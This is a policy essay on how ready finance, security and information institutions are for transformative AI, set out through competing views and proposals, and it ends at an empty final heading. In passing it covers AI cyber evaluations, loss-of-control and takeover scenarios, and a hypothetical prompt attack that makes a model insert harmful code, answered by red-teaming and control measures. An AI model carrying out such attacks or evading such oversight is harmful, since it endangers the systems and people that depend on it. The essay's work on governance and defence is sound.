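# Institutional readiness of finance, security and information systems for transformative AI

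## What it means for an institution to be ready for transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An institution is ready for it if it can see the problems the technology creates, understand them, act on them lawfully and in time, and recover when action fails. Readiness is most urgent in finance, international security, and the information system through which courts, scientists and the public establish what is true. People built the institutions in all three for a world in which humans made most decisions and produced most documents. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether those institutions, as they stand, can cope with rapid AI progress.

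### Transformative AI

The term's usual meaning comes from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) starts from the comparison to the two revolutions. Because that comparison leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky also lists three ways for AI to qualify. First, AI systems might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing another technology that drives such a transition. Second, they might perform, for roughly what it costs to hire people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of its wages. Third, AI might itself be the main driver of the transition, for instance as a means of surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

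Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, so it is defined by its abilities, while transformative AI is defined by its effects. Karnofsky thought that an AGI would probably count as transformative. But a system that could only read scientific papers, propose hypotheses and design experiments might also qualify, if it sped up technology enough, while lacking many ordinary human skills. The definition based on effects is more useful for institutions. A central bank needs to know how a model is affecting payments and lending, but it can do its job without settling whether the model matches people at everything.

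Karnofsky's definition sets a very high threshold, which readers tend to underestimate. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, partly because of loose talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, clarify the term by distinguishing three levels. All three involve practically irreversible change, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Narrowly transformative AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI shifts the basic measures of human welfare, as the industrial revolution did, and this is the level Karnofsky meant.

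The lower levels still matter for readiness because most institutions are responsible for a single domain. A change to warfare on the scale of the atomic bomb would test every defence ministry even if it left schools and shops largely unchanged. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also leave open whether smaller transformations have to come before the radical one. If they do, institutions get some warning and practice; otherwise, institutions have to prepare based on argument alone, which few are used to doing.

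As of December 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, for under $3 each on average. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026), both models compromised a hardened simulated company network without human help in every completed run, though their safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra starting access. Economic statistics show far less upheaval. According to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026), growth in output per hour over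 the year was at the low end of its recent range. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat a pervasive rise in productivity as a key sign of even the electricity-sized level.

### The five capacities of readiness

No single law or programme makes a government ready. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) describes readiness as a composite problem of capacity, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) names four parts of it: the capacities to observe, interpret, influence and adapt. Influence is worth splitting in two, since an institution can have the legal power to act without the means to act quickly, or the reverse. That gives five capacities:

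- Seeing: information about the problem reaches the institution.
- Understanding: its staff can work out what the information implies, including for parts of the system they do not oversee.
- Legal authority: the law permits the response that the problem calls for.
- Acting in time: the institution has the people, money and procedures to use its authority before the damage spreads.
- Recovering: it can restore essential services, or reverse its own mistake, when prevention fails.

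A hypothetical banking supervisor has the legal authority to order any bank to stop using software it judges unsafe. Eight of the country's ten largest banks use the same AI model to detect fraudulent payments, but no rule requires them to report this. One morning, a faulty update makes the model block wage and rent payments. For the first few hours, the supervisor cannot use its authority effectively because its staff do not know which banks to call or what to tell them to switch off. They can demand the information, but payments will keep failing while they wait for answers.

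If the supervisor had a register of every bank's AI suppliers, the weak point would be understanding. Its staff could see that eight banks use the same supplier and still not know whether all eight would fail together or whether each has a fallback. Even if they knew that and ordered all eight to turn the model off, the banks would need a replacement, such as an older system or people checking payments by hand. Without one, the order could do more harm than the fault. Good recovery also makes up for a lot of missing information. If every bank could return to its old system within an hour, the lack of a register would matter much less.

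Real institutions have similar problems. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) warn that the technical information reaching many governments and financial institutions may be months or even years behind the frontier, and they urge governments to collect data on how people use AI. They also describe how American social media platforms handled deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or recordings of people) when these first spread. The platforms removed deepfakes reported for breach of copyright but left up those reported for breach of privacy. They had received both kinds of report, but treated them differently because specific statutes backed only the copyright complaints.

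*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that, as of 31 August 2026, readiness across countries was relatively high for setting standards and monitoring risk signals. It was relatively low for controlling how organisations deploy AI, registering AI systems, and reporting incidents and near misses. One plausible explanation for the surprising gap between monitoring and incident reporting is that governments have set up monitoring offices faster than the channels for reporting incidents to them.

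Such scores can also rest on different kinds of evidence. A statute shows what an institution is allowed to do, so anyone who read only the imaginary supervisor's statute would have called it ready. Staff, budget and data show what an institution can do in practice, and only a real emergency or a demanding exercise shows what it does under pressure.

### Governance lag

Governance lag is the time between a technology creating a need for action and an institution acting effectively. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which covers robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, argues that public statements and preliminary consultations do not end the lag. Even officials who respond quickly to every deployment they can see may lag badly if firms report only a small share of deployments.

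In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn proposed that material conditions, such as machines and factories, usually change first, and that the customs, laws and governments suited to the old conditions catch up later. He called this delay cultural lag, and his main test of it was industrial accidents in the United States. By 1870 about 3.5 million American men worked in manufacturing, transport and trade, and at the accident rates of the 1910s about 3,500 of them would have died at work that year. The law still expected an injured worker to sue and prove negligence, and an employer could often avoid liability by showing that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Workers' compensation laws, which paid injured workers without a lawsuit, took hold in the states only after 1910, but by January 1922, 42 of the 48 states had one. Ogburn estimated the lag at roughly half a century.

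Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884, so ignorance of the remedy does not explain the half-century delay. Ogburn pointed to obstacles such as state legislatures that met only every two years, and to one class feeling the need for a change that the whole society had to make. In terms of the five capacities, legislators could see the accidents and had models to copy, but they failed to act in time.

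Critics fairly attacked cultural lag as subjective. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the idea lasted partly because it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing impartial. Ogburn could date the compensation laws to the year but could place the need for them only somewhere between 1850 and 1870. Any claim that regulators are late on AI has the same problem, because it depends on a judgment about when they should have acted. Measuring the delay from a verified signal, such as a documented incident, makes that judgment easier to check but leaves out the time when nobody was looking.

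David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why it is hard to act early. While a technology is young, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control. The effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build their economic and social arrangements around it, and those arrangements make it hard to change. An institution can therefore be strong in seeing and weak in acting, or the reverse, just because of when it examines a technology.

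Collingridge did not intend the dilemma as a reason for despair, though people often cite it as one. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) criticizes scholars for quoting the problem and neglecting the remedies. Collingridge advised societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer systems that tolerate error, and to manage how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. For example, a system of many small units leaves more room for correction than one that depends on a few very large ones. Societies can follow this advice without forecasting what will go wrong. A bank follows it by keeping two interchangeable AI suppliers.

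Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, call the mismatch between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. A chapter by the American law professor Gary Marchant contrasts exponential growth in computing power and biological knowledge with evidence that legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower over recent decades, which would widen the gap from both sides. One of its examples is a US clean-air statute that tied legal requirements to a particular ozone standard, even though it also told the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. Once the agency did so, applying the requirements as written would have been absurd.

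The ozone case is a good example of static law, but not quite of law being outpaced, because Congress itself had ordered the updates and could have drafted the law to allow for them. Marchant's suggested remedies fit that diagnosis: mandatory reviews, laws that expire unless legislators renew them, faster rule-making, and rules that state principles instead of detailed instructions. Rapid technical progress also does not by itself prove that the law needs changing. Andrew Askland, who introduces the volume, nevertheless argues against waiting until a technology nears public use. Lawyers who start late have more to learn in less time, he writes, and by then designers and users may have locked in choices that the law could once have influenced, as Collingridge also argued.

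### The three systems and their main bodies

In finance, central banks set interest rates, lend to banks in emergencies and oversee payment systems, and many also supervise banks. Two other bodies monitor the financial system as a whole. The G20 group of large economies set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the global financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to spot threats and agree on recommendations. The European Systemic Risk Board does similar work for the European Union, focusing on systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads and stops the whole from working. These two boards have the widest view of finance, but neither can give a bank orders. The Financial Stability Board relies on its members to carry out what they agree, and the European board issues warnings and recommendations whose recipients must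 act or explain why they have not.

In international security, defence ministries buy and test weapons and decide who may use them and on whose orders. AI security institutes are much newer government bodies that test frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, for dangerous capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks. Britain founded the first in 2023, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Nagar and Eaves, the British institute set up a hub in Silicon Valley to stay close to the frontier, and the two bodies have an agreement to share information. Their work is mainly seeing and understanding what models can do, and someone still needs the legal power to act when a test shows that a model is dangerous.

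The information system has no equivalent of a central bank, and relies instead on institutions such as courts, scientific journals and statistical offices. Courts decide disputed facts under rules of evidence, and in US federal trials the judge must check that expert scientific testimony rests on a valid method before a jury hears it. Scientific journals ask other researchers to review papers before publication. Statistical offices measure output, prices and employment, largely from surveys and administrative records. Governments rely on these statistics to track AI's effects on the economy, and a bipartisan group of US senators has already asked for better federal data on how AI affects work. All these institutions depend on material from outsiders, such as exhibits, manuscripts and survey answers, and need to be able to tell whether it is genuine.

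### Four views

Some analysts think existing institutions can cope, largely because many of their rules require certain outcomes regardless of the technology a firm uses. Others want governments to rebuild institutions before the old arrangements fail, giving them new powers, data and expertise. A third group would pace AI development so that capability grows no faster than institutions can handle. A fourth expects serious reform only after a crisis and thinks officials should have plans drafted by then.

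## The case that existing institutions and rules can cope

Societies absorbed electricity, cars and the internet largely by adapting institutions they already had, and some researchers and officials expect the same with AI. Their case has four premises:

- AI's effects arrive only as fast as people and organisations adopt it.
- Rules that require certain outcomes already bind firms, whatever tools the firms use.
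- Rules written specifically for AI may address the wrong problem if they come too early.
- General resilience protects against surprises that nobody predicted.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They group AI with electricity and the internet, whose effects were enormous but took decades to unfold. They argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. They call this the median outcome and give no probabilities for it.

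In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's unpredictable social effects make it a more serious challenge for institutions. They reject some readers' assumption that "normal" signals a defence of the status quo. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan criticize two camps. One expects superintelligence to remove every organisational and legal obstacle. The other treats existing professions, procedures and governance as fixed, and wants technology to fit them. The "missing quadrant" is the position that takes both AI's potential and the obstacles seriously.

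Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials that take years will hold back new treatments, so they ask how regulators could make drug testing faster. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but say that these "need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose". On this view, institutions cope by changing through ordinary lawmaking and administration.

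### The speed of adoption

A more capable model changes little until someone builds a useful product with it, people learn to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work, all of which takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Early use of generative AI was also limited. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours.

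Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Moving faster can be dangerous. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly inferring sepsis from the treatment for it.

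The economic record so far fits this account. The journalist Derek Thompson, who doubts the view's conclusions about safety, notes that even radiologists, whose jobs seemed vulnerable to automation, have seen rising employment and wages. But gradual early effects don't rule out a later jump, and *AI is not normal technology* (2026) calls it a non sequitur to infer from them that AI will follow the path of past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so even a system that improved its own design could not remove them. For example, a better model does not by itself change a hospital's procedures or a country's laws.

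That reply is more convincing about the economy as a whole than about financial supervision. A few large banks could hand much of their trading to similar AI agents within months, with little effect on national productivity. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no such rapid adoption in high-stakes work. They accepted that it would make safety regulation harder, and they wanted governments to track it.

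### Technology-neutral rules

Outcome-based rules are also called technology-neutral regulation. A bank required to restore payments within a few hours of a failure must meet that deadline whether the cause is a flooded data centre or an AI agent. Lawmakers do not have to rewrite the rule for each new technology, and a firm cannot escape it by changing software. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that most high-risk sectors already have such rules. Aviation regulators, for instance, held AI to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use.

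The Bank of England defended its existing approach to AI in finance after the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused it of a "wait and see" approach. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote on 1 April that the Bank had consulted firms in 2022 on whether its rules needed to change, and that many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to safe and responsible adoption. In 2023 the Bank issued principles for managing the risks of any model a bank uses, and deliberately included factors relevant to AI. Its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole system, had evidence that financial firms were not yet using generative AI or AI agents in a way that would pose systemic risk. Breeden therefore defended flexible rules backed by close monitoring, but she warned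 that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", and said the Bank would keep its approach under review.

The consultation is fairly weak support because firms have an interest in avoiding new rules, and a rule that presents no barrier to adoption may also do little to contain harm. The finding on systemic risk is stronger evidence, but it described the spring of 2026 and could go out of date quickly. In late June, FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quoted Breeden as saying that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents".

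Financial authorities elsewhere have made much the same choice on cybersecurity. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed responses to frontier AI in 11 jurisdictions. Authorities were generally reinforcing their existing rules on cyber risk and operational resilience (the ability to keep essential services running, or restore them quickly, when systems fail) rather than creating separate regimes for AI. The paper concludes that frontier AI "does not fundamentally change the foundations of cyber resilience", though firms must carry out established practices much faster and more intensively.

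On this view, AI mostly makes familiar attacks quicker and cheaper, so familiar defences still work. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one attacker used commercial AI tools to breach nine Mexican government agencies. Standard measures, such as installing software fixes and changing passwords, could have closed many of the weaknesses the attacker exploited. Crisanto and colleagues still recommend some extra safeguards for AI agents, including activity logs, human approval for high-impact actions, and a reliable way to stop an agent.

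Agreement among authorities is evidence of what they think will work, but not of whether firms can do what they ask. A British group of regulators and financial firms expects the time allowed for fixing software flaws to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours. For a bank that installs fixes once a month, this could make its whole way of meeting its obligations obsolete even if their wording stays the same.

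Outcome-based rules also bind only the firms they cover. In November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms, published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, setting out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), a technology company could fall within existing financial regulation if its AI arranges loans, facilitates payments or makes investment decisions for consumers. Technology-neutral law is strong in this respect because it can cover a company based on what its product does.

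A company that only supplies the underlying model to a bank is harder to regulate. In Britain, the Treasury can designate outside suppliers as critical third parties if their failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators may then oversee them directly. The regulators published their final rules for these suppliers in November 2024, but Breeden acknowledged in the letter that the Treasury had not yet designated any.

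### The danger of regulating too early

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that regulation can fix categories in law before anyone knows which ones matter. If a law labels all of insurance "high-risk", it treats an AI that reads scanned forms like one that decides claims. A law that recognises only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions gives firms no reason to develop better forms of partial oversight. And a law that makes the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for every use may be impossible to comply with, because the developer cannot foresee every use.

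Much early AI policy addressed systems that make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that generative AI overturned some of the assumptions behind a decade of that work. Generative models are so general and adaptable that they make a poor regulatory target, evaluations of them are hard to design, and responsibility is spread among many companies. The paper's conclusion only partly supports waiting. It calls for policymakers to keep whatever earlier policy still applies and to write new policies for the risks particular to generative AI.

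Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, has also warned that understanding and controlling powerful AI systems must come before regulating them (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). Waiting for that understanding runs into the Collingridge dilemma. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media is a difficult case for the normal-technology view. Investigators can usually trace the cause of a car crash, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still dispute how much harm recommendation algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act.

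Early rules can also help a technology spread. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a 2000 US law making electronic signatures valid built trust in online commerce, and that clear federal rules in 2016 spurred the use of small drones. So the premise is strongest as an argument against rules that sort AI systems into detailed categories or assign duties that nobody can yet carry out. It is a much weaker argument against rules that make firms disclose how they use AI and report failures. Narayanan and Kapoor support such rules because they produce knowledge that later regulation will need.

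### Resilience against surprises

Resilience is a system's capacity to deal with harm, and building it means preparing in advance to limit the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to approaches that depend on identifying risks in advance, because AI's risks are hard to identify before people use it. They also see limits to relying on lawsuits, since victims may struggle to prove what caused their loss. Much of the preparation for resilience requires no forecast, as a tested backup system helps a bank after a cyberattack, a power cut or a faulty AI update.

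Many of their proposals, including technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would be worth having under almost any forecast. Their support for making powerful models widely available is more contentious. They argue that wide access gives more defenders good tools and keeps organisations from all depending on one supplier. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a shared AI model could create the same weakness. But they admit that wide access might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one ever appeared.

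Resilience also helps more with some harms than others. A bank can restore its payment system, but it cannot make stolen records secret again, and the attacker in Mexico took data relating to up to 195 million people. Automation can also weaken manual fallbacks. A bank that plans to process payments by hand in an emergency has to keep paying and training people who know how, even though AI normally does the work.

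### Attackers can move first

The main objection to this view is that slow adoption restrains only people who follow procedures. A bank may spend a year approving an AI tool that a criminal can use the day it becomes available. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their May 2026 reply to Thompson. They say their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, but their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (2026) warns that attack and defence at machine speed can outpace human response, which raises systemic risk because financial firms share so much infrastructure.

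Kapoor and Narayanan answer that defenders can use the same capability, often to better effect than attackers. For years, free programs have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Although attackers had access to them, these programs became core defensive tools, partly because defenders know their own systems better and can test them more deeply. If governments had restricted the programs, determined attackers could have built their own while defenders went without. The same would apply to AI models that find flaws.

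Kapoor and Narayanan recall a rough period in the earlier transition, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they do not expect the AI transition to be smooth by default. They worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack security staff. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of these systems and to reward experts who report flaws in them.

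Their own account of adoption weakens their reply, because the slow organisational change that limits AI's disruption of the economy also limits how much defenders gain from AI. An AI model may find a flaw in minutes, but a hospital still has to test the fix, schedule downtime and install it, all at its own pace. Crisanto and colleagues cite a finding that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government critical list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. This objection is weaker for biological weapons, because an attacker must still obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skill, and governments can put checks at each step.

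Restricting access to the most capable models can give defenders some time, though probably not much. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber skills of leading open models, which anyone can download, trailed those of the best closed models by about four to seven months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept such short delays as long as defenders use them to prepare. They oppose relying on access limits as the main defence, because a single advance that made powerful models cheap to train could make all such limits ineffective at once.

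Preparing at that pace needs a government that can pass laws, fund weak defenders and coordinate many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US federal government is bad at this, after decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities to block action. This seriously weakens the claim that existing institutions can cope, at least in the United States. The government has taken some action. By September 2026, according to Crisanto and colleagues, a presidential order had created a clearing house to coordinate the discovery and repair of flaws in critical infrastructure. But such an order is the kind of unilateral action that Kapoor and Narayanan think governments turn to when ordinary policymaking stalls. They expect that governments that keep neglecting resilience will end up imposing more burdensome and less effective restrictions on AI.

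## The case for rebuilding institutions in advance, and what readiness would require

People who want to rebuild institutions in advance think societies may have only a few years to adapt to AI, rather than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They also think it will be too late to make some reforms by the time the need for them is obvious. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, makes the fullest case for this view. They define an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI systems overtake human researchers and then keep improving quickly.

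### A century of change in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that the amount of research AI systems could do was growing at least 25-fold a year, against about 4% a year for human research. The difference matters little while AI can do only part of a researcher's job. Once AI does as much research as all human researchers combined, total research effort would start to grow at close to the AI rate.

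They calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take a roughly 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade. To allow for slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment, they raise the requirement to about 10,000-fold. Research effort still increases ten-million-fold in their conservative scenario, in which training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement. They conclude that, unless countries agree to slow down, a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

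To show what this would mean for institutions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have pushed the government into a far riskier course. People would not think, vote or negotiate any faster. AI advisers could help them, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional timetables to keep limiting how well governments decide.

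The estimate of speed is the most doubtful part of this argument. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of rapidly self-improving AI rest on growth assumptions without enough support. His criticism applies most directly to the faster of MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenarios, and they give accelerating self-improvement only about even odds. Their conservative scenario excludes it, but still assumes that AI will match human researchers and that extra thinking can largely make up for scarce experiments.

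If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a century of inventions could arrive in ten years without social change speeding up as much. But attackers do not have to wait for wide adoption, so the acceleration would affect security institutions well before it affected schools.

### What cannot wait for later AI

If AI becomes that capable, governments might reasonably plan to use it to solve some of the problems it creates, but other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that waiting sometimes makes sense. For example, there is little reason to spend more on searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon search far faster. But AI that could help a small group seize control of a country may exist before AI that could help the country stop them, and the group would then control later systems.

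Some preparations also take years, no matter how capable the available AI is. Countries negotiate treaties slowly, officials need time to learn a subject, and most of the leaders in office when events speed up will have been chosen earlier. Certain bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival countries might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the gains from advanced AI to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one is clearly ahead, it has no reason to share.

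Officials also need access to AI tools to benefit from their advice. In 2025, civil servants in sensitive American and British posts could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to change procurement and confidentiality rules and train staff before a crisis. How much this would help depends on how much the tools improve officials' work.

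The point about slow preparation is the strongest of these because it holds even if superintelligence never arrives. A banking supervisor needs years to recruit and train examiners who understand AI, whether the models are slightly or vastly better than today's. The point about bargaining is weaker because a deal made before anyone knows who will win has to bind the winner afterwards, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very hard.

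### Three needs

In *The closing window for AI governance*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, draws on ten scenarios it developed to identify three things governments need. The first is technical expertise spread throughout their institutions. The second is a faster policy process, so that officials can evaluate and change rules as AI changes. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, and the think tank expects it to be difficult to amend. The third is better foresight that pairs scenarios with specific, quantified projections. A central bank could plan around an estimate of what share of trades AI agents will make in three years, but can do little with a story about agents trading with one another.

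The think tank also warns that the AI Act may be premature and could lock regulators into a path that does not fit how AI develops. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it distrusts detailed early rules and wants governments to know more and adapt faster, so its position is closer to theirs than the label "rebuilding in advance" suggests. They differ mainly over how much time governments have to adapt.

Quantified foresight is the most contentious of the three needs. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* argues that sound governance cannot depend on any single forecast of progress through 2030. A government can meet that objection by using several projections or by making plans that do not depend on likelihoods.

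### Planning for capabilities

Pandemic influenza topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) treat this as a warning against preparing for whichever disaster looks most likely. They want governments to work out which capabilities they would need across many different crises, as defence planners already do.

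Planners start by building a library of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues chose four types of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each type, planners pick three yes-or-no features and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the features are whether anyone intends the harm, whether only a few people have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Planners then have to consider cases they might otherwise skip, such as widely available agents causing damage that nobody intended. American planners did not use this kind of check, and 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a national list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism.

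The next step is to list capabilities, each as an action applied to a target. For example, "contain" applied to "deployment" is the ability to cut off a model that is already in use. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 such capabilities.

Raters then consider each capability in each scenario. They answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
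- Would the response fail without it?

They also score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3, and write down their reasons before the scores.

Finally, the government chooses a rule for ranking the results. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability earns a point for each scenario in which it is needed, its effectiveness is rated at least 2 and its side effects are rated no more than 2. A government that cares most about the worst disasters could count only the most severe scenarios and only capabilities with no substitute. It can switch between rules without redoing the ratings.

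The pilot covered just 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings of each, so its results are only illustrative. The team judged that a government would have to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every ranking rule except one, which counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Containing a deployed model met that test in 32% of scenarios, and mobilising institutions in only 4%. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a gap in any one of them could make the whole response fail.

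Mengesha and colleagues recommend two cheap first steps: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking which working contacts a government already has with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators. Britain tested all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, but no British body is responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments. Mengesha and colleagues' method identifies what a government should be able to do, but it does not measure whether a particular government can do it or determine when it should act.

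### An early warning system modelled on bank supervision

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a way to decide when to act, based on the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators made individual banks hold more capital and began watching for many banks getting into trouble together. The proposal would apply both ideas to frontier models that AI companies use inside their own operations. Companies get the most capable versions first, and most product rules bind them only when they release a model.

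One of the system's two layers carries warnings to people who can respond. "Finders", such as company testers and independent researchers, report dangerous capabilities or security failures to a government coordinator. The coordinator ranks the reports by severity and sends them to expert groups of "defenders", who have response plans ready.

The other layer turns a model's risk into safety requirements, much as bank rules demand more capital for riskier loans. Mehta proposes three measures:

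- Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It equals C × A × R, where C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is how many systems and users it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry.
- Cumulative Red-Team Hours adds up the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for less if the tester depends on the company or has limited access to the model.
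- The Alignment Robustness Score, from 0 to 1, records how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities jump, as some bank capital rules do during lending booms.

### From warning to decision

Mehta works through the numbers for a hypothetical Model X, which about 400 researchers at one company use as an agent. It can write code into a pipeline that feeds other software. Suppose that an outside tester discovers a prompt that makes Model X insert harmful code there. In the American version of the system, the response would run as follows:

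1. The tester sends the coordinator a report with the evidence, where the model runs and what security surrounds it.
2. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that handles export controls, receives the report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation checks it and finds that the same trick has worked on a second company's model. Neither company could have seen this alone.
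3. The coordinator alerts the defenders responsible for cyber threats. They follow their prepared plan and tell both companies to isolate the models and withdraw access.
4. The coordinator calculates what safety requirements Model X should face.
5. The company applies them, and independent evaluators test the model again. In an extreme case, the defenders would take the matter to the National Security Council.

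For the fourth step, Mehta gives Model X a training compute of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Their product is 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the 5 × 10²⁵ threshold for the strictest tier. But the company has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. The coordinator uses these high estimates, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵, so the partial disclosure puts Model X in the strictest tier.

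The model also falls short on testing. Testers have logged 1,680 hours, but the company's own staff worked 1,200 of them, and after weighting only 588 count towards the minimum of 1,000. The model's robustness score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The coordinator therefore calls for the company to suspend the model's access to the pipeline until an independent audit, restrict its network connections, and add no new users or tools. All these thresholds are illustrative.

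Neither American agency has a mandate to demand such reports or enforce the result, so nobody in this chain could force the company to comply. Mehta therefore proposes a voluntary pilot that could later become law. The defender groups would include government evaluators, outside experts and AI company staff, but Mehta does not list financial supervisors, which leaves another gap if banks run the affected software.

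The scores might also give false assurance. Mehta admits that auditors cannot check AI capability against a balance sheet, and that no central bank can rescue the system if a dangerous model spreads. The reporting chain is therefore more convincing than the formulas, and it would be useful even if the coordinator ranked reports by judgment alone.

### What readiness requires

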